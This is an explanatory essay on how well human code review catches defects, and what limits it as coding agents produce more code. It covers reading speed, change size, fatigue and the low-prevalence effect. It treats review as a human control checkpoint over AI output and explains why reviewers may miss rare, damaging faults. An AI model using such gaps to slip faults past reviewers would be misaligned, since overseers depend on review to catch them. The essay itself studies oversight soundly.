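# Limits of human code review as the volume of AI-written code grows

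## Code review and what it is meant to catch

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed software change before it joins the code that a team shares and runs. The reviewer looks for mistakes, asks questions, and either approves the change or sends it back. Companies such as Microsoft and Google work this way, and so do most large open-source projects. For decades the practice depended on people writing code about as fast as other people could read it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and submits whole changes. Coding agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

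Software organisations now disagree about whether a person must read every code change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require human review of every change. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code. Judging between these positions requires knowing what a review consists of and what it tends to catch.

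### From proposal to merge

Suppose a website that sells train tickets charges some customers twice because they press the payment button twice. A developer, or a coding agent assigned by a developer, edits the payment code so that the site ignores a second request from the same customer within a minute. The author then proposes the edits as a single set, with a written description. Such a set is called a change, though GitHub, a site where teams host shared code, calls it a pull request and Meta calls it a diff.

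Automated tests run next. These small programs call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One might simulate two quick clicks and check that the site charges only once. If a test fails, the author usually has to fix the change before anyone else spends time on it.

Then one or more reviewers open the change in a tool that shows the old and new code together and marks every added and removed line. Newman and colleagues describe how reviewers comment on particular lines and the author answers or revises, until the reviewers accept the change or somebody closes it. On the ticket site, a reviewer might ask what happens if the first payment fails and the customer has good reason to press again. The author never thought of that case, so no test covers it. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shared code, and the team can build and run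 the new version of the site.

*Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) examined the policies of 25 open-source projects. It found that most review a change before merging it, while some let trusted developers merge first and expect the core developers to read the change later.

Reviewing code before merging it matters a good deal when the author is an AI. A proposed change is only text, and it cannot charge a card or delete a record until someone merges or runs it. A person can therefore stop wrong or harmful AI output before there is damage to undo, and in this sense code review counts as human control over AI.

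Code review does not cover the actions agents take while they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its own Claude models, describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it isolated the cause. Any review of a resulting code change would have come after those actions.

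### From inspection meetings to review tools

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described the formal ancestor of code review, a procedure that IBM had been using for about three years. An inspection normally involved four people in fixed roles: the program's designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. After an overview of the design, each participant studied the material alone. The group then met, and a reader, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once. Participants pointed out errors as they noticed them, and the moderator recorded each one with its type and severity. The group did not look for solutions in the meeting, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time.

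The author then fixed every recorded error, and the moderator checked the fixes. If the fixes changed more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan's results were strong. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of one 4,439-statement program caught 82 percent of the errors found by the end of its first six months in use. In an IBM systems programming project, the share was about two thirds. Both percentages are shares of known errors, so undiscovered faults do not lower them, and Fagan warned that the IBM data could not represent every situation.

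A full inspection in systems programming took 90 to 100 person-hours. Rigby and colleagues report that industry adopted the method only sparingly, and that developers complained about the time it took and the trouble of arranging meetings. Open-source projects, whose contributors rarely worked in the same building, reviewed changes by email instead. An author sent a change to a mailing list, anyone interested replied, and the discussion continued until the project accepted or rejected it. Companies later built tools around the same idea. By 2013, more than 40,000 developers at Microsoft had used its internal tool, CodeFlow, in which reviewers comment on lines of code whenever it suits them.

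This lighter form has no trained moderator, no reading aloud, and no required record of errors. How much care a change receives now depends mostly on who reviews it.

### What developers expect and what reviews deliver

The best-known study of the newer practice is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 paper by Bacchelli and Bird based on research at Microsoft. They watched 17 developers and testers review code and interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

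When asked why they review code, 44 percent of the programmers ranked finding defects first, and 39 percent ranked improving the code first, meaning making it more readable and consistent without correcting errors. Respondents also valued review as a way to hear of better solutions, spread knowledge, and keep the team aware of changes. Some programmers copied a whole mailing list into their reviews solely to keep everyone informed. Managers also often mentioned team awareness, and frequently justified it by transparency, which included preventing anyone from secretly making a harmful change.

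The comments did not match the survey responses. Code improvements made up 29 percent of the comments, while defects made up 14 percent and ranked fourth of nine categories. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a missed corner case, and only five concerned security.

A count of comments is a crude measure, since one remark that stops a data leak matters more than fifty about variable names. It also cannot show how many defects the reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many the changes contained. Bacchelli and Bird considered whether the changes had few real defects, but their interviews suggested another explanation. Several people complained that reviewers pick on formatting because it is easy, and a senior developer recalled reviews in which someone had commented on formatting and overlooked security problems. Bacchelli and Bird concluded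 that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught".

Their explanation is that reviewers often do not understand a change well enough to find its defects. The second largest category of comments was questions and answers about the purpose of a change, and programmers rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding. A reviewer can spot a misleading name by reading a single line, but to see that the ticket site will now refuse a legitimate second attempt at payment, the reviewer has to know how the site handles failed payments, and the code for that may be in a file the change does not touch.

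In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 371 from 23 reviews by students. They distinguished mainly between functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, and evolvability defects, more commonly called maintainability defects, which make the code harder to understand or modify. On the ticket site, a payment that never goes through is a functional defect, while two near-identical copies of the payment code are a maintainability defect, because a later developer may correct one and forget the other.

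Excluding false alarms, 77 percent of the defects in the industrial reviews and 85 percent in the student reviews concerned maintainability. An earlier study by Siy and Votta found a similar pattern across 130 inspection sessions, where 60 percent of findings were about maintainability, 18 percent were functional, and 22 percent were false alarms.

These proportions differ from Fagan's, but the two studies measured different things. Fagan counted only conditions that cause a malfunction or a departure from the specification, and his teams inspected code before anyone had tested it. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the review team agreed was a lapse in quality, and the programmers had tested their code before review, which removed many of the functional defects. Present-day review mostly resembles the second case because automated tests run first, leaving reviewers to find what the tests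 missed.

Maintainability defects also matter. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, developers working on the more poorly structured of two systems that did the same job took 28 percent longer to add features and 36 percent longer to fix errors. Tests that only run a program cannot detect this kind of problem. The evidence suggests that review has long been good at keeping code intelligible to the next person and has caught some functional errors. There is weaker evidence that a reviewer will notice a subtle or well-hidden fault.

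All of these figures describe code that people wrote. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026, and 71 percent of those who answered the question said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Half agreed that review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28 percent disagreed. The survey recorded developers' perceptions and did not measure what their reviews caught, but the answers suggest AI is changing the purposes of review as well as its volume.

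### How much code AI now writes

AI writes most of the new code at the companies that build the leading models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026. Google's engineers still have to approve the AI-generated code.

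The share appears to be lower elsewhere. DX, a firm that collects data on software teams, asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports an average of about 30% for the first quarter of 2026. Developers' estimates are imprecise, particularly when they have rewritten half of what an agent produced.

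*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a figure that is lower still. It covers more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and finds visible signs of AI use in 17 percent of proposed changes by the second quarter of 2026. That is a minimum, because much AI-written code carries no label. The four figures cannot be averaged, since some are shares of lines and others are shares of whole changes. But the figures for Anthropic and Google leave little doubt that reading and approving code is now a larger part of an engineer's work there than typing it. Anthropic expects its people eventually to stop writing code and only review it, and it already has an AI reviewer read each proposed change before it can merge.

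### Four conditions for a meaningful checkpoint

Fagan thought that every checkpoint in a project needed explicit criteria for passing it, and that without them it was "too negotiable to be useful". It makes sense to set such criteria for human approval in code review too, especially if approval is the main thing a person contributes to the software. A working test is whether a person has read the change, can detect the faults that matter in it, understands it well enough to take responsibility for it, and can refuse it.

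Code review depends on someone reading the change, but some projects have long accepted changes without confirming that anyone did. Rigby and colleagues describe a practice on Apache and Subversion, two established open-source projects, in which a core developer posts a change and asks for responses by a certain time. If nobody replies, the other developers are assumed to have read the change and agreed. That may work well among a few experts who trust one another, but it means a change can be approved without anyone else having read it. A silent approval in a modern tool, one with no written comment, leaves much the same doubt.

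Whether a reviewer catches a fault depends as much on the fault as on the reviewer's diligence. A reviewer may read every line of the payment change and improve several of them, yet have no realistic chance of noticing that it exposes card numbers. What matters also differs between pieces of code, so a reviewer whose comments are all sound may still miss the important problems. The size of the change and the speed of reading also affect what a reviewer catches.

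Besides spotting faults, a reviewer who answers for a change must understand it well enough to explain why it exists, what it does when something goes wrong, and why approving it was reasonable, including to colleagues who ask after an incident. Familiarity with the surrounding code makes a large difference. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91 percent of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. A security specialist might spot a dangerous line in the ticket site's code without knowing whether the change fixes the double charging.

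A reviewer's power to refuse a change depends partly on the project's rules. On the shared open-source repositories that Rigby and colleagues studied, any core developer could veto a change, and the project would then leave it out, or remove it if someone had already merged it. A reviewer who can only comment has less control, however good the comments are. The power to refuse also depends on timing. If the ticket site merges a change first and reviews it the next morning, the reviewer can still have it removed, but customers will have been making payments through it all night.

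## Change size, reading speed and defects found

Many software teams follow the advice that, to review code well, a person should read 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. If those numbers are right, they limit how much agent-written code a team can check. They come largely from one study of developers at Cisco, run by a company that sold code review software.

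### The Cisco study

That company, SmartBear, made Code Collaborator, a tool for reviewing changes in a web browser. Developers at Cisco used it for ten months, until May 2006, while working on MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system. SmartBear's summary in CM Crossroads, a trade publication, reports totals of 50 developers on three continents, 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code.

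Cisco wanted every change reviewed, and a check on its server blocked any unreviewed change. Reviewers commented on lines and logged each defect with a type and a severity. A review closed only when every reviewer agreed that nothing remained to fix. The tool automatically recorded the lines of code, the person-hours and the number of defects.

SmartBear judged the reviews by defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed. Density was much lower in reviews of more than 200 lines, so SmartBear called 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density was also lower when people read quickly. SmartBear put the top speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour in one part of its summary and 300 to 500 in another. It suspected that anyone who read more than 1,000 lines an hour was not looking at the code at all.

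SmartBear derived its time limit partly from its limits on size and speed. It reasoned that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. It added that its own evidence and other research show that performance drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort.

Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* draws on the full write-up to explain how SmartBear counted defects. The company did not fully trust the defect records in its database, so it picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random, read the discussions, and counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. By that definition, a clearer comment counts the same as a fix for a crash. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61 percent of the sampled reviews found no defects,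 so all the defects behind the density figures came from about 117 reviews.

Cisco's own developers did not keep to the limits. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the recommended maximum. A few very large changes may account for much of the excess.

SmartBear had an obvious interest in showing that quick reviews in a web tool work as well as formal inspections. It reported that Cisco's reviewers found defects seven times as fast as reviewers in four studies of older methods. As Conley notes, SmartBear admitted that no team at Cisco had inspected the same code using an older method. The company had less reason to favour any particular number of lines. The main problem with the line limits is the measure SmartBear used to find them.

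### Why density falls as changes grow

Suppose a reviewer spends about an hour on every change and finds nine defects each time, however long the change is. Defect density then behaves like this:

| Lines in the change | Defects found | Defects found per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 90 |
| 300 | 9 | 30 |
| 600 | 9 | 15 |
| 1,800 | 9 | 5 |

The reviewer finds the same number of defects in the longest change as in the shortest, but defect density drops from 90 to 5 because density is the number of defects divided by the number of lines. On a chart, density falls steeply at first and then levels off as changes get longer. Anyone looking for a size limit will see a bend among the small changes, but where it appears depends partly on the scale of the axes.

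Cisco's reviews came close to this pattern. According to Conley, reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94 percent of them, regardless of size, although a few small reviews had especially high rates. SmartBear concluded that the hourly rate was constant and told readers to expect about 15 defects an hour.

A constant hourly rate of finding defects would also produce the speed limit, even if reviewers' judgement didn't get worse as they read faster. Defect density equals defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour, so a reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour will record 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 33 at 450 and 15 at 1,000. The average density in the Cisco sample was 32 defects per thousand lines, and this reviewer would fall below it at speeds above about 470 lines an hour. SmartBear reported a similar threshold, with reviewers slower than 400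 lines an hour above average and 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 below it.

Long changes are still unsafe. If the code contains 30 defects per thousand lines, the 300-line change in the table had nine, and the reviewer found them all. The 1,800-line change had 54, and 45 of them went into the product. In this calculation, the reviewer missed those 45 because an hour of reading finds only about nine defects, not because the reviewer became overwhelmed after 400 lines. Splitting the long change into six parts would then gain nothing unless somebody also spent an hour on each part. For a team with a queue of agent-written changes, reading time would be the limit, and smaller changes would help only if they led people to read for longer in total.

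SmartBear later stated the result more strongly, advertising a white paper with the claim that defect density "is almost zero after 400" lines. A density of 5 defects per thousand lines means nine defects in an 1,800-line change, even though it looks close to zero on a chart scaled to fit densities above 100.

### Risky code and careful readers

The number of defects reviewers find also depends on how many the change contains. Renaming a function in forty files may change 1,000 lines with almost no chance of a mistake, while a ten-line fix to payment code could contain several mistakes. If small changes tend to be delicate fixes and large ones tend to include a lot of routine editing, reviewers will find more defects per line in small changes even when they read both equally well.

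SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, described a related problem in an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. When a team has to change risky code, Cohen said, it gives the job to its best people, and the reviewers take extra care and point out every small flaw. The records then make a good programmer look careless. Cohen was warning against judging programmers by their defect counts, but the same problem arises when judging reading speeds by defect counts. Reviewers who know that code is risky will read it slowly and will also find more defects in it because of the risk, so the slow reading itself might have contributed little.

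Cause and effect can also be reversed, because finding defects slows a review. A reviewer who spots one has to work out whether it is real, write a comment and perhaps argue with the author, which all adds to the review time. A review that finds ten defects would be slower than one that finds none, even if both reviewers read at the same pace.

Reviewers at Cisco sometimes took widely different amounts of time to review the same code. If the slower reviewers were also more careful or experienced, telling faster reviewers to slow down would not produce the same results.

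A low defect density can result from good code or poor reading, and the figure alone doesn't show which. In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change to reviewers. Reviewers never found more than 30 defects per thousand lines in those reviews, and most often found none. The authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. SmartBear read a sample of these reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code, and concluded that the authors had corrected their own mistakes. Conley leans towards the explanation that the notes narrowed what reviewers checked, and points out that the study never reports how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines.

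### Measuring the share of defects caught

A better measure is the share of existing defects that a review catches, which requires an estimate of how many there were. Data from the Personal Software Process, a training method for programmers, come closer to providing one. Participants write a series of small programs and record the time they spend on each step, the lines they write, and the defects they introduce and remove. They review their own design and code before testing, which then exposes some of the defects they missed.

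*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. It used regression as well as mixed models, which can allow for differences between individual programmers. Review speed still had a significant effect on the share of defects removed when the analysis accounted for developer ability and other aspects of the process. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code.

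This is stronger evidence than Cisco's, because it does not depend on density and it accounts for individual skill. The programmers read code they had just written themselves, at half the speed SmartBear allowed, and still missed a large part of the known defects. A colleague might do better with fresh eyes or worse for lack of background, and we cannot tell which from these records.

Paulk's earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), estimates the size of the effect with a regression on the defects found in testing 1,758 programs from the same kind of course. Each extra hour of code review per thousand lines was associated with about 1.5 fewer test defects per thousand lines, against an average of 31.6. Slowing down from 400 to 200 lines an hour adds two and a half hours of review per thousand lines, which by this estimate would prevent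 about four of the 31.6 defects, or 12 percent. The estimate is rough because the model also holds constant the number of defects found during the review itself. Programmer ability, measured by the test defects in each person's first three programs, accounted for about 35 times as much of the variation in test defects as review speed did.

In the same regression, larger programs had fewer test defects per thousand lines. Reviewer overload cannot explain this pattern, because poorer reviewing would have left more defects for testing to find. The pattern supports the suspicion that defect density tends to fall with size for reasons that have little to do with review quality.

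All of these programs were course exercises, and the programmers chose how fast to read. A person who reads slowly may also be careful in other ways that a measure of ability doesn't capture.

### Experiments on the review process

Experiments can deal with that problem by assigning conditions at random. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes an 18-month experiment at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company, where six developers were building a compiler with more than 55,000 new lines of code. Whenever a piece of code was ready, a researcher drew its reviewers at random from a pool of 11 developers. The researcher also randomly assigned the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of review sessions (one or two) and, if there were two, whether the author would repair the defects from the first before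 the second began. A researcher attended 125 of the 130 meetings to make sure that the records were accurate.

Across 88 inspections, neither team size nor the number of sessions significantly affected the number of defects found. Repairing defects between sessions made the process much longer without increasing the number found. The researchers dropped the single-reviewer condition after seven inspections, so the team-size result mainly compares two reviewers with four. It provides little evidence about review by one person, which is how many changes are approved today.

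The results varied widely within every condition. Porter and his co-workers later found that differences among reviewers, code authors and pieces of code explained far more of this variation than how the process was arranged. They concluded that better techniques for detecting defects would improve inspections more than better procedures would. Paulk's figures for programmer ability fit with this. If the reviewer matters more than the procedure, a rule about lines per hour guarantees little about any particular review.

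In the Lucent data, Porter and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.40 between code length and the number of defects found. Longer pieces tended to yield more defects, though length accounted for only about 16 percent of the variation. The correlation would be zero if reviewers always found the same number of defects, as in the fixed-yield calculation. One likely reason for the correlation is that the experiment set no limit on preparation time, so reviewers could spend more hours on longer code. A fixed yield better describes reviewers with a fixed amount of time than reviewers in general.

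The researchers at Lucent did not vary the length of the code or the speed of reading. *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, a more recent experiment, came closer to doing so. In it, 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed a new feature and a refactoring, which is a reorganisation of code that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Some participants received both in one change, and others received them as separate changes. Those who received separate changes looked for context differently, but they found no more defects and understood the purpose of the changes no better. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, both groups had the same total amount of code to read, so on the fixed-yield account they should have found about the same number of defects.

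### Records from large projects

Researchers have used the records of large open-source projects to study whether better reviewing leads to better software years later, which small experiments cannot show. With these records, they can compare how people reviewed each part of the code with the defects that users reported after release. In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2016) studied Qt, VTK and ITK, three widely used collections of code for building other programs. They found that software quality was significantly linked to review coverage (the share of changes that received a review), how actively reviewers participated, and how much expertise they had.

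A later replication reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. In both projects, the apparent influence of the review measures was unstable and changed with the procedure for choosing the model's variables. Models without the review measures fitted the data as well or better. A component's size, earlier defects and authorship were more closely related to its defects after release. The replication also suggested that the review measures had looked important because changes that nobody discussed tended to involve files with a long history of defects. Such files would probably have had more defects later even if reviewers had discussed the changes more.

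In large projects, reviewing habits vary with the age, difficulty and ownership of the code, and their effects are hard to separate statistically. The records are therefore poor evidence for any precise benefit from reviewing more changes or discussing them more, but it would be wrong to conclude that review does nothing.

The largest dataset on change size comes from *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which covers 330,343 merged changes of at least two files each, from 182 open-source projects. The researchers counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next change to that file was a bug fix. The share of such files did not rise or fall steadily with change size. It was more than 60 percent in changes of two or three files, 35 percent in changes of exactly ten, and over 59 percent in changes of more than twenty.

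Rahman and his co-workers suggest that very small changes give a reviewer too little context, while very large ones spread attention too thinly. That is plausible, but their measure of hidden bugs is imprecise. It classified 57 percent of all files as having them, and the next change to a file may well repair something that had been wrong for years. The overall association between size and later fixes was also weak, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They warn against treating ten files as a target.

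In the study, each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7 percent, so adding ten files cuts those odds by roughly 60 percent. Reviewers seem to make a limited number of comments, which are spread over more files in a longer change. Receiving comments did not indicate that a file was safe, since files that later needed a fix had been somewhat more likely to receive them. This is probably because reviewers could tell that the code was difficult but could not find everything wrong with it.

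Duerschmid's online textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* states that a study of 212,687 changes in 82 open-source projects found 66 to 75 percent of all defects in changes of 200 to 400 lines. This figure is not reliable. The chapter credits *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), but that paper's abstract contains no count of defects and no comparison by size. The abstract describes the same number of changes and projects, but it covers how a language model scored the changes for quality against six engineering skills and how well language models rewrite the descriptions of changes. Even a genuine figure of this kind would be weak evidence about reviewers, since the share of defects found in changes of a certain length depends on how many changes of that length there are.

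### How firm the limits are

The advice to read slowly has the best support. Slower reading was associated with catching more defects both at Cisco and in the course records, and in the course records the association held after adjusting for ability. Nobody has shown that performance drops sharply at a particular speed. Researchers and companies have recommended speeds from 200 to 500 lines an hour, a difference that matters for planning because a thousand lines take five hours at the lower speed and two at the higher. Paulk's estimate suggests that halving reading speed brings a modest gain in defects caught.

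At the extremes, common sense is a better guide than these studies. A reviewer who covers 1,000 lines an hour spends an average of 3.6 seconds on each line. That may be enough to check renamed variables, but it is hardly enough to work out what happens when a payment fails.

The evidence for the 400-line limit is much weaker. A reviewer with an hour to spare will probably miss more defects in a long change than in a short one. But dividing by a larger number of lines would produce the sharp drop in the Cisco data anyway, and neither the experiment on splitting changes nor the open-source records show a threshold. A team that treats 400 lines as a safe size may approve a 390-line change in five minutes and believe that it has followed the rule. It would be more useful to ask how long the reviewer spent reading and whether they knew the code.

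The limit of 60 to 90 minutes depends on whether people get worse at finding defects as they tire. The limits on change size and reading speed do not support this time limit.

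## Fatigue, workload and habituation in reviewers

The advice to stop reviewing after 60 to 90 minutes is based on the assumption that tiredness builds up over a single sitting. Attention can also decline over shorter or longer periods. A reviewer may read the last file of a change less carefully than the first, rush because a dozen other changes are waiting, or gradually stop checking an author whose work has always seemed fine. These problems need different remedies, because reordering the files doesn't reduce a reviewer's workload and a day's rest doesn't undo months of growing trust.

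### Within one change

Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically, and many reviewers read them in that order. According to slides by Bacchelli (2022), reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and almost 40 percent of their moves were to the next file in the list. A file's name can therefore affect when a reviewer reads it and possibly how well.

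In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied 219,476 changes from 138 popular Java projects and found that files that came later in a change received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for the number of edited lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. They also checked 100 changes by hand and found only eight in which a reviewer commented once on a problem and expected the author to fix it in later files too, so this practice probably does not explain the drop.

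The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed five short files totalling fewer than 300 lines. Two of the files each contained one planted defect. One denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, although the documentation promised them 10 percent. The other was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost to British addresses. Each participant saw one of the defective files first and the other last, in random order.

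| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 people (61%) | 18 of 50 people (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 people (52%) | 24 of 56 people (43%) |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one in the second easily could be. Fregnan and colleagues report the discount result as 64 percent lower odds of finding the defect. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it, so the share who found it fell by less, about two fifths.

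The results may have differed between the defects because finding them requires different kinds of reading. One participant habitually looks for a "break" in every such block, having forgotten it in the past. A reviewer can do that without understanding what the program is for. To notice the missing discount, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and see that the two don't match. Fregnan and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it, and one defect of each kind is too few to establish it.

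Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have missed more in the last file because they gave it less time. When the researchers revealed the missing discount, 73 percent of participants said the file's position had not affected whether they found it.

The pattern is much weaker in project records. Rahman and colleagues found that 56.7 percent of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 percent of files in thirtieth position. Alphabetical order is not random and tends to group files from the same folder, so the difference may come from the kind of code as much as from tired reviewers. The experiment is better evidence, and it gives authors and tool makers a reason to put the most important files first, which takes almost no effort.

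Reviewers also have to remember what they read in one file when they reach another. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether working memory, the short-term store used while thinking, limits what reviewers find. Fifty people, mostly professional developers, reviewed a 31-line change and then two more of 233 and 490 lines, all with planted defects. Forty-five of them also took a memory test in which they remembered letters while doing arithmetic.

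People with better memory scores found somewhat more of the defects that require combining several parts of the code, with a correlation of 0.24. Memory made no difference to how many other defects they found. Time spent reviewing was a better predictor of what people found than memory was.

One of the defects that spanned several parts of the code was a pair of values passed in the wrong order, which a reader can only notice by comparing two places. Reviewers found it in 76 percent of reviews of the small change, but found similar mistakes in the 490-line change only about a third of the time. This drop could reflect overloaded memory, although it was not clearly larger among people with weaker memories. Participants also read the larger changes faster, at roughly 500 and 1,200 lines an hour compared with roughly 220 for the small one, calculated by dividing lines by average review time.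 Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes had overwhelmed people or whether people had chosen to put in less effort.

A better order might reduce the load on reviewers' memory. *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, objected that alphabetical lists leave reviewers to work out the connections, and proposed keeping related pieces of code together. In the experiment, people found a median of 10.1 defects an hour in the orders that the theory favoured and 7.0 in the others. However, results varied so much between individuals that the difference could be due to chance, and the experiment had fewer participants than planned. There is reasonable evidence that position in the list matters, but not yet that a better order helps reviewers find more defects overall.

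### Across a queue of changes

On average, participants in the same experiment spent 30 minutes on the first of the two larger reviews and found 3.7 defects, compared with 21 minutes and 3.0 defects on the second. The order of the two changes was random, so the second was probably not harder, and fatigue seems the obvious explanation.

But reviewers did not find fewer defects per hour in the second review. Dividing average defects by average time gives about 7.4 defects an hour in the first review and 8.6 in the second. Reviewers also caught the swapped values in the 490-line change about equally often, in 17 of 50 opportunities when that change came first and 18 of 50 when it came second. They seem to have stopped earlier rather than reviewed less effectively. The hours people had already worked and how fresh they felt predicted little. The drop in time was smaller among developers who took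 part at their workplace, which suggests that motivation played a role. The experiment may still understate fatigue, because 37 people gave up during the larger reviews and the most tired may have been among them.

The best evidence on real review queues comes from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) studied 28,127 reviews of changes merged in 2013. When a later change fixed a bug, they traced the lines it removed to the change that had last edited them, and blamed that earlier change if it was older than the bug report. By this method, reviewers had approved a change that introduced a bug in 54 percent of the reviews.

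That share is probably too high. Two earlier studies of Mozilla gave figures of 30 and 42 percent. Mozilla kept feature requests in the same system as bug reports, and the researchers treated both as bugs, so sound code that somebody later extended could count as faulty. In a sample they checked by hand, about 9 percent of the blamed changes had been blamed only because a fix altered comments, blank lines or formatting. However, the method also misses some bugs, including those that nobody has fixed yet.

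Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers with more requests waiting were more likely to approve a faulty change, both across Mozilla and in each of its three largest modules, after allowing for the size of the change and the reviewer's experience. The effect was modest. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, having ten requests waiting instead of none raised the chance of approving a faulty change by about 4 percentage points across Mozilla and 11 in Firefox for Android. Doubling the size of a change raised it by about 7 points. The models explained only 12 to 17 percent of the variation between reviews.

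A reviewer with a long queue is not necessarily tired. Someone with twenty requests waiting may be rushing, or may be the specialist who receives the hardest code. More experienced reviewers approved fewer faulty changes, which gives managers a reason to send them more work, but doing so also lengthens their queues.

### Sustained attention and rare faults

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators were missing German submarines during the Second World War. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. This decline is among the most reliable findings in research on sustained attention, though *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026)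 notes that its cause is still disputed after more than 75 years.

Reading code differs from watching a radar screen because a reviewer can go back to a line of code, whereas a radar signal vanishes if the operator looks away. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which resembles driving on an empty highway, from more active sustained attention, which resembles driving through a city at rush hour. Reviewing a difficult change is closer to city driving. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* attributes the decline mainly to monotony and much less to difficulty. If the same is true of code review, reviewers are most at risk when they approve their thirtieth routine update of the day. This research supports taking breaks, but not a specific limit of 60 or 90 minutes, because the accuracy of Mackworth's watchers fell fastest in the first half hour.

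Searching for things that are rarely there is a closer comparison. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening work such as reading mammograms, the image stays in view until the reader moves on. The same is true of code under review.

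*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably decline. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most missed targets to mind wandering.

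If code reviewers behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of faults as coding agents improve, though the number they miss may still fall. Suppose that Wolfe's laboratory figures applied to code. If half of 1,000 changes were faulty, reviewers would miss 7 percent of the 500 faults, or 35. If only ten changes were faulty, they would miss 30 percent of them, or three. The software would be much safer, but it would be dangerous to rely on those reviewers to stop a rare fault that could do great damage.

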